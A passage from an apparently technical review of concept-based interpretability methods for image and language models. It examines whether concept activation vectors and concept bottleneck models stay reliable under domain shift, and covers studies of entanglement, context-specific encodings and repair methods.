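The choice of layer raises a more basic doubt about whether the TCAV score depends on the photographs at all. Schwinghammer and colleagues took the activations just after the last convolutional layer, close to the output. If everything above this layer is linear, the melanoma output is a weighted sum of the activations, and its gradient consists of those weights, which are the same for every photograph. For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the conceptual sensitivity is 0.4 for every photograph in every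 collection, so the TCAV score is always 1, even for photographs that don't show a lesion.

A non-linear layer in between makes a change possible. Take the output

2 × max(0, a₁) − 3 × max(0, a₂ − 1),

where a₁ is positive. The gradient is (2, 0) when a₂ is below 1 and (2, −3) when it is above 1, so the sensitivity to the same CAV is 1.2 for some photographs and −1.2 for others. A new camera would change the TCAV score if it pushed a₂ across 1 in many photographs.

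The paper does not describe the layers above the chosen one. Since the CAVs and the models were the same for every collection, the small differences in the scores must come from gradients that vary between photographs. Many of the models are therefore not purely linear above that layer, but they may be close to linear. Computing the scores at an earlier layer would be a harder test, and so would including photographs unrelated to skin, such as pictures of cats. If the scores for those were just as stable, the stability would be little evidence of how the models treat lesions.

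Schwinghammer and colleagues contrast the steady TCAV scores with the models' predictions, which they say generalise poorly to new domains. If a model makes more mistakes on a new camera's photographs but its TCAV scores stay the same, users can't tell from the scores that it has become less accurate. The researchers suggest studying how concept scores relate to prediction accuracy, in the hope that models with high scores also predict better in new domains.

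### Damaged photographs

Zhang and colleagues looked at the concept scores of individual images in their three CLIP-based bottleneck models (label-free, post-hoc and DCBM). They passed each test image through the models twice, once clean and once damaged. The ten kinds of damage included fog, motion blur, noise, dead pixels and missing scan lines, each at five levels of severity. The models were not trained on damaged images.

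The table gives the results for ImageNet at the highest severity, averaged over the ten kinds of damage. Overlap is the number of concepts in both the top five before the damage and the top five after it, divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Model | Top concept changes | Overlap of top five | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 91% | 0.08 | 70% | 27% |
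| Label-free | 83% | 0.16 | 75% | 35% |
| Post-hoc | 82% | 0.16 | 72% | 32% |

On photographs of birds, the top concept changed in 89–100% of images. By contrast, CLIP's activations for clean and damaged copies of an ImageNet image had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.59 for each of the ten kinds of damage, and 0.72 across all ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the change to the concept scores. But whether 0.59 (an angle of 54 degrees) counts as well preserved depends on how similar CLIP's activations are for two unrelated photographs.

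A photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo shows how a small change can reorder the concepts. DCBM converts its 2,048 concept scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so each one is tiny. The cockatoo's top concept scored 0.00066. When the researchers switched off about 7% of the pixels, its score fell by only 0.00008, to 0.00058. But before the final layer uses a score, the model subtracts the concept's average and divides by its usual spread, which was 0.00003 for this concept. The standardised score therefore dropped from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model changed its prediction to "American egret".

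This mechanism makes the problem worse in DCBM, but it is not the whole cause. The other two models do not force their scores to add up to 1, and their top concept still changed in more than 80% of images. Some of these changes may be harmless, since the label-free and post-hoc models each have 4,589 concepts for ImageNet, and two near-synonyms could swap places without misleading anyone. Such swaps are less likely to explain the low rank correlation over all the concepts, which was between 0.41 and 0.48 for the three models (1 would mean the order had not changed).

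An explanation should change when the prediction does, and many predictions changed. It is more worrying when the prediction is still correct but the top concept changes. The table implies that this is fairly common. For one model, the top concept changes in 91% of images and 27% are classified correctly, so the two groups must overlap in at least 18% of images. The minimum is also 18% for the label-free model, and it is 14% for the post-hoc model.

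The failure is also hard to notice. In DCBM, the overall size of the concept scores changed by less than 0.1% even at the highest severity, so a monitor that checks only size would miss the failure. To detect it, a monitor would have to compare the order of the concepts, which is difficult in use because there is no clean copy of the image to compare against.

These results are compatible with stable TCAV scores. In the label-free and post-hoc models, each concept score is a weighted sum of CLIP's activations, and each class output is a weighted sum of the standardised concept scores. The gradient of the class output with respect to CLIP's activations is therefore the same for every image, however damaged. A TCAV score computed from those activations would not change, even though the highest-scoring concepts do. TCAV measures how the output would respond to a concept, while the bottleneck's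 scores describe which concepts the model detects in one image.

### Keeping the concepts that move least

Some concepts are more fragile than others. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's score changed on average when they damaged an image. In DCBM, the scores of most concepts changed by about 0.05, and those of the most fragile by about 0.12. The stable concepts came from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones from small, thin, blurry slivers. Concepts ranked similarly by fragility under all ten kinds of damage, so a developer can identify the fragile ones without knowing in advance which fault a camera will have.

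They then removed the most fragile concepts and retrained the final layer on clean images. The table shows accuracy on damaged images at medium severity.

| Model | ImageNet, all concepts | Gain from pruning | Birds, all concepts | Gain from pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 45.1% | +1.3 | 35.1% | +9.5 |
| Label-free | 53.2% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +3.2 |
| Post-hoc | 49.7% | +0.7 | 50.8% | +1.8 |

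Random subsets of the same size always did worse than the full set, so the gains come from choosing the right concepts. Pruning lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc model on birds, where the drop was 1.6. But it recovers little accuracy on ImageNet. A linear classifier on CLIP's activations, without any concepts, reached 56.7% on the same damaged images. Although pruning improves accuracy, Zhang and colleagues point out that the remaining concepts still shift.

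### Changing the bird instead of the photograph

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the content of pictures, which noise and fog leave intact. They made altered versions of the same picture using an image generator with a built-in list of concepts. To do this, they either added noise to the numbers from which the generator builds the whole picture, or switched individual concepts on or off before it drew the picture. They then compared an ordinary ResNet50 with a post-hoc bottleneck model on the altered pictures.

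For pictures of birds, the researchers could switch 15 concepts. Switching one changed the ordinary network's prediction in 42.7% of cases and the bottleneck model's in 45.0%. Switching ten changed about 90% of each model's predictions. The researchers still describe the bottleneck's concept scores as comparatively stable, because the distance between the lists of scores before and after the change remained limited, rising from 1.87 for one switched concept to 4.46 for ten.

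This seems to reverse the result for damaged photographs, where the concept scores were the unstable part. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because the order of the scores can change a lot even when the distance is small. If three scores change from (0.50, 0.49, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.49, 0.50), the distance is only 0.03, but the order is reversed. If they change from (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.1), the distance is ten times as large, but the order stays the same.

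The kind of change matters even more, because concept scores should stay stable only when the concepts themselves have not changed. If someone paints a bird's white belly black, the score of a good "white belly" detector should change. If the image has fog or dead pixels, the belly is still white and the score should stay the same. In the bottleneck model, the class depends only on the concept scores, so those scores must have moved far enough to change the class in 90% of cases.

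The distance is also a poor guide to predictions because how many predictions change depends on how similar the classes are. The researchers repeated the experiment with RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten very different classes. Switching ten of its 18 concepts moved the scores by 5.20, more than in the bird experiment, but changed only about 6% of the predictions. Similar bird species are easy to confuse, whereas a truck with a few wrong attributes is still closer to a truck than to a bird.

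Earlier studies disagreed about whether a bottleneck makes a classifier more robust, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the studies changed and measured. In their tests with random changes, models with and without a bottleneck differed significantly only when five concepts of a bird were switched, and then the bottleneck model did worse. Against deliberate attacks, the bottleneck model did better when the attacker altered the image generator's starting numbers and worse when the attacker altered the concepts. All the pictures were generated, so real photographs may give different results.

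### Shape and size adapt better than colour

Whether a concept carries over to a new domain also depends on the concept. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a network to split a picture into objects and predict properties such as shape, size and colour for each. They trained it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with evenly coloured objects, and then applied it to CLEVR-Tex, in which the objects have complex textures.

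The network transferred poorly without further training. After fine-tuning on the textured pictures, it recognised size with 98.5% accuracy and shape with 91%, but colour with only 22%. Transfer from textured to plain objects gave about 90% accuracy for every concept, including colour. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a network must be trained on varied surfaces to learn a robust representation of colour. In CLEVR, an object's colour is nearly uniform, so a network can recognise it from cues that no longer work on a patterned surface.

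Colour was also the hardest of these three concepts to predict before any shift. When only 1% of the CLEVR pictures had concept labels, accuracy was 88% for size, 71% for shape and 22% for colour. With labels for every picture, accuracy for colour reached 91%. The failure on textured objects may therefore be partly due to how much labelled data colour needs.

Shape did not always adapt either. A network trained on three-dimensional scenes failed completely on flat versions of them, even after fine-tuning, while one trained on the flat versions could adapt to three dimensions. Tiwari and colleagues suggest the first network relied on cues such as shading, which flat pictures lack.

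These experiments test how easily a network can relearn a concept in a new domain. The results are useful to someone who wants to share a list of concepts and retrain the detectors, but they provide little evidence that old detectors would work unchanged. The network also differs from those TCAV is usually applied to, because it is trained to store each property in a separate part of its activations.

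### Adapting the bottleneck to the new domain

*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) proposes using unlabelled images from the new domain to adjust a deployed model's concept detectors and weights when they do not fit those images. The paper distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a low-level shift, such as noise, the concepts in the picture stay the same, so their scores should too. In a concept-level shift, the concepts change but the class does not, as when a waterbird appears on land.

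The second kind can greatly reduce a bottleneck's accuracy. In the Waterbirds training pictures, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and the test pictures reverse this. A post-hoc bottleneck model fell from 97.8% accuracy to 32.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. A linear classifier on the same CLIP activations fell from 97.4% to 54.1%. The bottleneck's concept list contained no parts of a bird, so the model could use little except the background.

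Because the new images have no labels, the method first guesses their classes. It takes the more confident of two predictions, one from a linear classifier trained on the original images and one from CLIP's comparison of the image with the class names. It then makes three adjustments:

- It moves the concept vectors so that the scores for each class resemble those in the original domain.
- It retrains the final layer to reproduce the guessed classes.
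- It adds a few new concept vectors, in case the original list lacks something that the new domain requires.

The first adjustment uses the average and the spread of each class's scores in the original domain. Suppose the only concept is "beach", and its score averages 0.8 for waterbirds and 0.2 for landbirds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. A noisy picture of a waterbird scores 0.5, so its squared distance from either class, measured in standard deviations, is (0.3/0.1)² = 9. If a small change to the vector raises the score to 0.7, the squared distance to the waterbirds falls to 1 and the squared distance to the landbirds rises to 25. The method minimises the logarithm of the first distance divided by the second, which here falls from log(9/9) = 0 to log(1/25) = −3.2. It also penalises large changes to the vectors.

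The table shows accuracy in the new domain before and after adaptation, for three kinds of bottleneck. The learned concepts are vectors optimised for accuracy and had no names to begin with. The last column gives the accuracy of the better of the two classifiers that supply the guesses.

| New domain | Post-hoc | Learned concepts | Label-free | Better source of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with damaged images | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 | 81.2 → 84.6 | 84.1 |
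| CIFAR-100 with damaged images | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 54.8 | 55.3 |
| Waterbirds, backgrounds reversed | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 | 46.2 → 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Metashift, new surroundings | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 | 83.7 → 93.9 | 94.7 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from another hospital | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 93.2 | 93.7 |

The largest gain, almost 29 percentage points, is on Waterbirds. But in most cases adaptation brings the bottleneck close to the accuracy of the classifiers that supplied the guesses. It improved the bottlenecks that had been less accurate than these classifiers and worsened the three that had been more accurate. Without labels from the new domain, a developer cannot measure accuracy there and so cannot tell whether adaptation helps or hurts.

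Adaptation also changes the explanations. In Waterbirds, land-related concepts began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues consider this a success because the explanation now reflects the new images, but the model still relies on a coincidental link between background and bird. The added concepts are more encouraging, since automatic captions described three of the five as feathers, wings and beak, which identify a bird in any surroundings. However, the method moves the concept vectors without checking that their names still fit, so a vector for "beach" that has moved to fit noisy pictures may no longer stand for beaches.

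### Training the final layer to ignore the style

Another approach prepares the model for new domains before it sees them. A classifier trained on photographs may recognise apples by their red colour and waxy surface, but a pencil sketch lacks both and keeps only the round shape. In *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) use CLIP's text vectors to reduce the influence of such domain-specific concepts in bottleneck models based on CLIP. Their method needs no pictures from the new domain.

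They asked a language model for 200 styles of image, such as sketches, clip art and 3D renderings. For each style and class, they subtracted CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "a photo of an apple" from its vector for "a sketch of an apple". Comparing the difference with each concept vector predicts how the concept's score would change if the photograph became a sketch. During training, they add a penalty to the usual classification error:

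L = L_class + λ × average of |W · Δ|,

where W contains the weights of the final layer and Δ the predicted changes in the concept scores. Suppose that turning a photograph into a sketch lowers the score for "red" by 0.10 and the score for "round" by 0.01. With weights of 2 for "red" and 1 for "round", the apple output falls by 0.21. With weights of 0.5 and 2, it falls by only 0.07, so the penalty favours the second set. No concept is deleted, but the final layer relies less on those that depend on the style.

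The table shows accuracy for bottleneck models with concepts from a language model, trained on photographs and tested on other kinds of image.

| Test images | Without the penalty | With the penalty | CLIP without concepts or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings of birds | 56.2% | 59.6% | 52.8% |
| Clip art of animals | 84.2% | 87.7% | 90.3% |
| Sculptures of animals | 74.6% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
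| 3D models of vehicles | 63.2% | 68.0% | 66.3% |

Models with concepts from people or from ConceptNet also improved, by 1.8 to 5.3 points, and accuracy on photographs stayed the same or rose slightly. The gains are consistent but modest. On clip art and sculptures, CLIP does better when it compares the image directly with the class names, so training on photographs still makes the model less general.

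The penalty helps somewhat even when the list of styles does not include the one being tested. For paintings of birds, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6% when the list contained only unrelated styles. Zeng and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, asking the language model for concepts that all styles share, but this helped only in some cases. One reason is that a shared concept can look different in each style, as a deer's antlers do in a photograph and a cartoon.

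The change in the final layer also affects the explanations, because domain-specific concepts become less prominent among the highest-weighted ones. An explanation based on roundness is more likely to apply to both photographs and sketches than one based on redness. But the method does not correct the concept scores. If CLIP wrongly scores a sketched apple high for "waxy surface", the final layer will give the error less weight, but anyone who reads the score or reuses the detector will still be misled.

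## Is the cause misleading examples, or concepts encoded differently in each context?

These repairs reduce the harm from a bad concept score but don't explain why the score is wrong. One possible cause is misleading examples, such as beds that always appear next to lamps. The other is that the network encodes the concept differently in each context, so that a bed in a tidy room and a bed with a dog sleeping on it shift the activations in different directions.

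If the examples are misleading, collecting better ones, such as beds without lamps and lamps without beds, may produce a vector that works in every domain. But if the network encodes the concept differently in each context, no choice of examples will produce such a vector, and a concept library would need a separate one for each context.

The vectors alone are not enough to identify the cause. In the earlier example with varying lighting and foliage, two datasets gave perpendicular vectors for stripes, although the network encoded stripes the same way in both. A network that encoded stripes differently in photographs and sketches could produce the same pair of vectors.

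### Entanglement, tested on artificial pictures

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three properties that can make a CAV misleading: entanglement, spatial dependence and inconsistency across layers. To test them, the researchers built Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures. Each picture contains four objects that each have a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". Because there is a class for every combination of two or three concepts, a network can be accurate only if it handles every concept correctly. The researchers therefore know which concepts should matter for each class.

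A CAV v for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

for all activations a⁺ from examples of the second concept and a⁻ from examples without it. A "red" vector is entangled with "triangle", for instance, if it gives triangles higher values than other shapes.

Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all combinations were equally common, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, every triangle was red and every red object was a triangle, and the two vectors were almost as similar as two "red" vectors from different runs.

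Even the weaker association changed the TCAV scores. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In the second, "red" also scored high. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably does not use red and that the score is misleading. But a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would also get these pictures right, because every red object in them is a triangle. Pictures of striped red squares would be a better test.

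The experiment also leaves open whether the entanglement came from the examples or from the network merging the two concepts during training. The researchers drew their "red" examples from the shapes that occur in each version, so in the second version all of them were apparently triangles, which may be why the vector leans towards triangles. One could test this by showing the same network red squares and circles and learning a new vector from those. If the new vector still responded to blue triangles, better examples would not be enough.

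In photographs, some entanglement clearly comes from the examples. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the vectors most similar to "sidewalk" were those for bicycle, road and hedge. Nicolson and colleagues point out that many hedges in the examples are beside a path or road.

Concepts that exclude each other can also affect each other's vectors. In Elements, the "red" vector pointed away from "blue" and "green", so it represented "red, not blue and not green". The effect was weaker with six colours than with three. This would be expected, because k evenly spread directions that sum to zero have a pairwise cosine similarity of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues expect little of this effect in natural photographs, where concepts are rarely so clearly exclusive.

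### The same concept in another place or another layer

A CAV is spatially dependent if it gives higher values to a concept in one part of the picture than in another. This can happen in a convolutional layer, where the vector has separate entries for each position. Nicolson and colleagues detect it by calculating the length of the vector's entries at each position. When they learned a vector from stripes on the left of the picture, the lengths were large on the left.

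They then trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the score for "stripes on the right" often did not differ significantly from that of random vectors. Two probe datasets could therefore disagree about "striped" only because the striped objects are in different places. But position probably explains little of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used 512 activations, one for each channel, with no separate values for each position.

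Two vectors from different layers are consistent if adding either of them has the same effect on the rest of the network. Let f be the computation that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be a linear function, or a linear function plus one that repeats exactly along v₁. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this requirement. Suppose f(a) = max(0, a), the most common non-linear step, and v₁ = 1. Adding v₁ to a = 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, so v₂ would have to be 1, but adding it to a = −3 leaves the output at 0, so v₂ would have to be 0.

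In a ResNet50, even vectors optimised for consistency had some error. Ordinary "striped" vectors had more error, but less than random vectors. The researchers suggest that each layer represents a different part of the concept. Images generated to match the "car" vector showed box-like shapes in earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars in later ones.

TCAV scores can therefore depend on the layer. In Elements, "cross" seemed to raise the output for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next, although the linear classifiers were at least 93% accurate at every layer tested. To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues define a score that is 1 if a concept appears to change a class's output in the same direction at every layer, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. Most results were largely consistent across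 layers, with an average score of 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, but 23% and 14% of scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower, which makes the conclusions drawn from those results doubtful.

### How the negative examples changed a medical concept

Nicolson and colleagues also applied their checks to a ResNet50 that recognised melanoma with an AUC of 0.91. They learned CAVs from a collection in which experts had marked each medical sign as regular, irregular or absent. The linear classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60–75% accurate when the negative examples were images in which the sign was absent.

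The new negative examples also changed what the vectors represented. The vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should point in different directions, but each sign's regular and irregular vectors were now often more similar to each other than to any other vector. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern did not appear with random negative examples.

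The researchers suspect that the shared negative examples were responsible. Both vectors separate lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them, so both partly stand for "vessels are visible". The two vectors still differ a great deal, with a similarity of only 0.11, but the ranking is the reverse of what their names imply. A relative CAV would be a better test of whether irregularity matters, because it separates irregular from regular structures directly.

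The TCAV scores did not reveal this problem. With either kind of negative example, irregular signs tended to have high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful scores, because one set detects its concepts poorly and the other seems to represent the wrong concepts.

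Better examples did help detect possible sources of error, such as black borders around the image. The "dark borders" vector was strong mainly at the top of the picture. After the researchers randomly flipped the example images, the detectors for borders, dark corners and rulers became more accurate. The scores were still hard to interpret because rulers appeared to raise the melanoma output at one layer and lower it at another.

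Nicolson and colleagues recommend learning CAVs at several layers, checking whether related concepts are as similar as expected, and mapping where in the image each vector is strong. They also warn that a high score may come from an entangled concept. These checks can expose a bad vector without showing whether a good one exists.

### Regions instead of directions

If a network encodes a concept in several separate ways, there may be no single vector that represents it well. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network has to keep these four classes apart, but nothing in its training requires it to put the two striped animals on one side of a flat boundary and the other two on the other side.

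Suppose a layer has two activations, with zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (−1, 1) and cows at (1, −1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Each group's average is (0, 0), so the difference of averages gives no direction. A probe dataset with only zebras and cows would give the "striped" vector (0, 1), while one with only tigers and lions would give (0, −1). Each vector classifies every animal in its own dataset correctly and every animal in the other incorrectly. Combining the datasets would not produce a vector that works for both.

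Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region, which may consist of several clusters. They start from a kernel κ, a function that is large when two points are close together, and define the concept density at a point h as

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, a⁺) − average of κ(h, a⁻),

where a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations of the examples with and without the concept. If κ is e raised to minus the squared distance, the density in the example is +0.48 at both striped animals and −0.48 at both plain ones. Because calculating the density is slow with many examples, they use a support vector classifier with the same kernel to draw the region's boundary.

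They compared these region classifiers with linear ones on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The region classifiers were clearly more accurate on all three, especially in the later layers. But the digit and heartbeat networks had only two or three convolutional layers, and the experiment does not show that the clusters correspond to different contexts.

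Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with the fraction of a class's examples that lie inside the region. This fraction's correlation with the true share of examples that have the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison favours the new score because it estimates how common the concept is in a class. If every cow stands on grass, the new score for grass will be high even if grass doesn't affect the network's prediction.

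Regions are also of limited use in a new domain. They can cover several clusters if the probe dataset includes examples from all of them. But if photographs from a new camera form a cluster far from every example, the density there is close to zero, and there is no basis for deciding whether the concept is present.

### Where transformers carry the signal

A good concept vector can also seem unreliable because of where a researcher looks for the concept. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, process an input as tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each token's activations matched a concept vector. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the image tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without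 the concept. Yet most images with the concept contained at least one token above that threshold.

The researchers therefore used only the highest-scoring token to decide whether a concept was present. With vectors from linear classifiers in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, this gave an F1 score of 0.83 on everyday photographs, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. For emotions in text, the highest-scoring token gave 0.45 and the best alternative 0.35. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold, but with vectors from sparse autoencoders, performance hardly depended on this percentage.

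Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern by the way tokens exchange information. In a simplified model, an attention head that reads and writes along the concept vector changes the score s of token i to

s_i + λ × (weighted average of all tokens' scores),

where token j has a weight proportional to e^(γ s_i s_j), and λ and γ are positive constants. A high-scoring token therefore pays most attention to other high-scoring tokens. Suppose that 20 tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 1. After one step the scores are 0.07, 1.29 and 2.71. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.42, and the gap below them only to 1.22. If such steps continue for long enough, the high scores become similar again relative to their size, but the researchers argue that real networks have too few layers to reach that point.

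This could also explain some failures. A small chair in a large room may produce one very high token score but a low average, so a detector that averages the scores could fail on a new collection even if its vector is right. Goldberg and colleagues set their thresholds with labelled data from the same collections they tested on, so it is still unknown whether using the highest token score also transfers better.

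### CARE: one shared direction and a correction for each context

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, address both misleading examples and different encodings. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), needs two labels for every training example, one for the concept and one for the context. It then predicts the concept from the score

w₀ · h + r_z · h + b,

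where h is the list of activations at the last token, w₀ is a direction shared by all contexts, r_z is a residual for context z, and b is an offset. Both directions have length 1, and each residual is perpendicular to w₀. For an input from an unknown context, one can use the shared direction alone.

Suppose the shared direction for "plural" is (1, 0), and the residual is (0, 1) for simple sentences and (0, −1) for complex ones. The complete directions are then (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular even though they share a component. If b = 0 and a plural subject in a simple sentence has activations (0.5, 1), its score is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

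CARE learns the shared direction and the residuals together by minimising the prediction error within each context. One optional term trains each residual to predict the concept on its own, and another penalises a shared direction that works much better in some contexts than in others.

In one test, the concept was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The contexts were simple phrases, such as "The grandfather", and phrases with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of the plural ones were in phrases with a relative clause. Karlekar and colleagues tested the directions on data with the same correlation, no correlation and the reverse correlation. The table gives the accuracy at layer 10 of GPT-2.

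| Method | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 99.7% | 92.0% | 85.9% |

A detector that responded only to the type of phrase, and not to the subject, would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference of averages got almost exactly those scores, because it cannot cancel a distractor that appears with the concept 95% of the time.

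The shared direction shows that GPT-2 encodes grammatical number in partly the same way in both kinds of phrase. A much better single direction existed than the one logistic regression found, so logistic regression failed mainly because its examples were misleading. The residual added only 1.4 percentage points in the reversed test, which is little evidence of a separate encoding.

It is less clear why CARE found the better direction. Karlekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with some context labels flipped at random. When they flipped half, the labels no longer contained information about the type of phrase, yet the shared direction was 88.0% accurate in the reversed test, compared with 83.5% with correct labels. The improvement over logistic regression on GPT-2 therefore does not depend on correct context labels. It may come from another part of the training, such as the fixed length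 of the vectors.

The residual can also learn the misleading correlation. In the reversed test, adding it lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 12.8% for Gemma-2B and from 79.4% to 6.1% for Ministral-3B. Nearly all the simple phrases in the training data had singular subjects, so a residual could reduce the training error by pushing every simple phrase towards "singular". Therefore, a residual that changes the predictions does not prove that the model encodes the concept differently.

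### Harmful requests and toxic statements

A second task was to distinguish harmful requests, which a model should refuse, from harmless ones. The contexts were direct requests and requests disguised as role play or hypothetical questions. When the correlation was reversed, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 94.5% to 46.5% for Gemma-2B, while that of the shared direction fell only from 91.0% to 81.5%. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 44.5%, worse than guessing, although logistic regression's was even lower, at 33.6%.

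Karlekar and colleagues also tested the directions on 400 requests from a dataset they had not trained on. For Gemma-2B, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best other method. At two layers of Qwen2.5-7B, it was 64.7% and 67.9% accurate, about three points above the best other method at each layer.

The third task was to recognise toxic statements about groups of people. The training data covered eight groups, with 65% of the statements about LGBTQ people and 5% about each of the others. The researchers then tested on statements about five groups absent from the training data: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities. These groups had no residual, so any transfer had to come from the shared direction. The shared direction had the highest average accuracy in each of the three combinations of model and layer, and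 was best in 11 of the 15 individual comparisons.

This is good evidence that part of the concept carries over to new groups. The evidence that the groups also have their own encodings is mixed. When all eight training groups were equally common in the test, adding the residual raised accuracy from 61.5% to 68.0% at layer 9 of GPT-2 but lowered it from 83.1% to 73.8% for Ministral-3B. There were only 356 training examples, and each of the smaller groups had about 18, which is very few for learning a residual.

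### Swapping the residuals

Karlekar and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether a concept is encoded differently in each context. They give each example the residual of another context and measure how much accuracy falls. In the example above, the plural subject with activations (0.5, 1) scores 1.5 with its own residual but 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 with the residual for complex phrases, so it would be wrongly classified as singular. If swapping residuals changes nothing, the shared direction alone accounts for the accuracy.

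To check the test, they used real GPT-2 activations as background noise and added concepts whose structure they had chosen. The table shows accuracy when the correlation between concept and context is reversed, and the effect of swapping. The CARE figures are for a version that penalises differences in error between contexts.

| How the concept was encoded | Logistic regression | CARE with residual | Loss from swapping |
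|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 99.7% | 99.7% | Close to zero |
| Shared and context-specific parts | 100.0% | 100.0% | Small |
| Context-specific part partly opposes the shared one | 95.8% | 99.7% | Large |
| Conflicting directions with no useful shared part | 54.1% | 96.4% | Large |

The swap test gave the right answer in all four cases. The last row also shows that a single vector can fail when the encodings differ, while a method with residuals still works.

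However, the artificial data do not reproduce the failure in the grammar task. In the first row, the concept has one shared direction and the context is misleading, but logistic regression is still 99.7% accurate, compared with 19.2% on real sentences. The swap test may also be harder to interpret on real data, because swapping a residual that has learned a misleading correlation would change the accuracy even if the concept were encoded the same way everywhere.

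### What would decide the matter for image models

These experiments show that misleading examples cause large failures and that different encodings could also cause them. They do not show how often different encodings occur in real networks. CARE's evidence covers three concepts in four fairly small language models, and the swap test had known answers only for concepts that the researchers had added.

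CARE also needs context labels. When the contexts are two image collections, the labels are already known, but a hidden context within one collection, such as beds with sleeping dogs, is harder to label. Delzer and Bender (2026) encountered this problem in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which compares ways to correct image classifiers that rely on coincidences. Many of these methods need a label for each group of images, but labelling by hand is often infeasible, and an automatic tool that clusters heat maps worked poorly on complex features and very small groups.

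A decisive experiment on images would hold everything constant except the concept. One could take photographs of chairs from ADE20k and Pascal, erase the chairs with editing like OCCAM's, and record how one network's activations change. The average change in each collection would give the direction for "chair" in that collection. Lamps and carpets would cancel out because they would be in both versions of a photograph. Pahde and colleagues measured directions this way for concepts they had added to images, but they did not compare natural concepts across collections.

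Comparing the "chair" directions from two halves of the same collection would show how much agreement to expect. If the ADE20k and Pascal directions agreed about as well as those from the two halves, misleading examples would explain the low similarity that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for "chair". If they agreed much less, the collections might still contain different kinds of chairs, so researchers should also insert the same chairs into photographs from both. If the directions still differed, that would mean the network encodes a chair differently depending on its surroundings.

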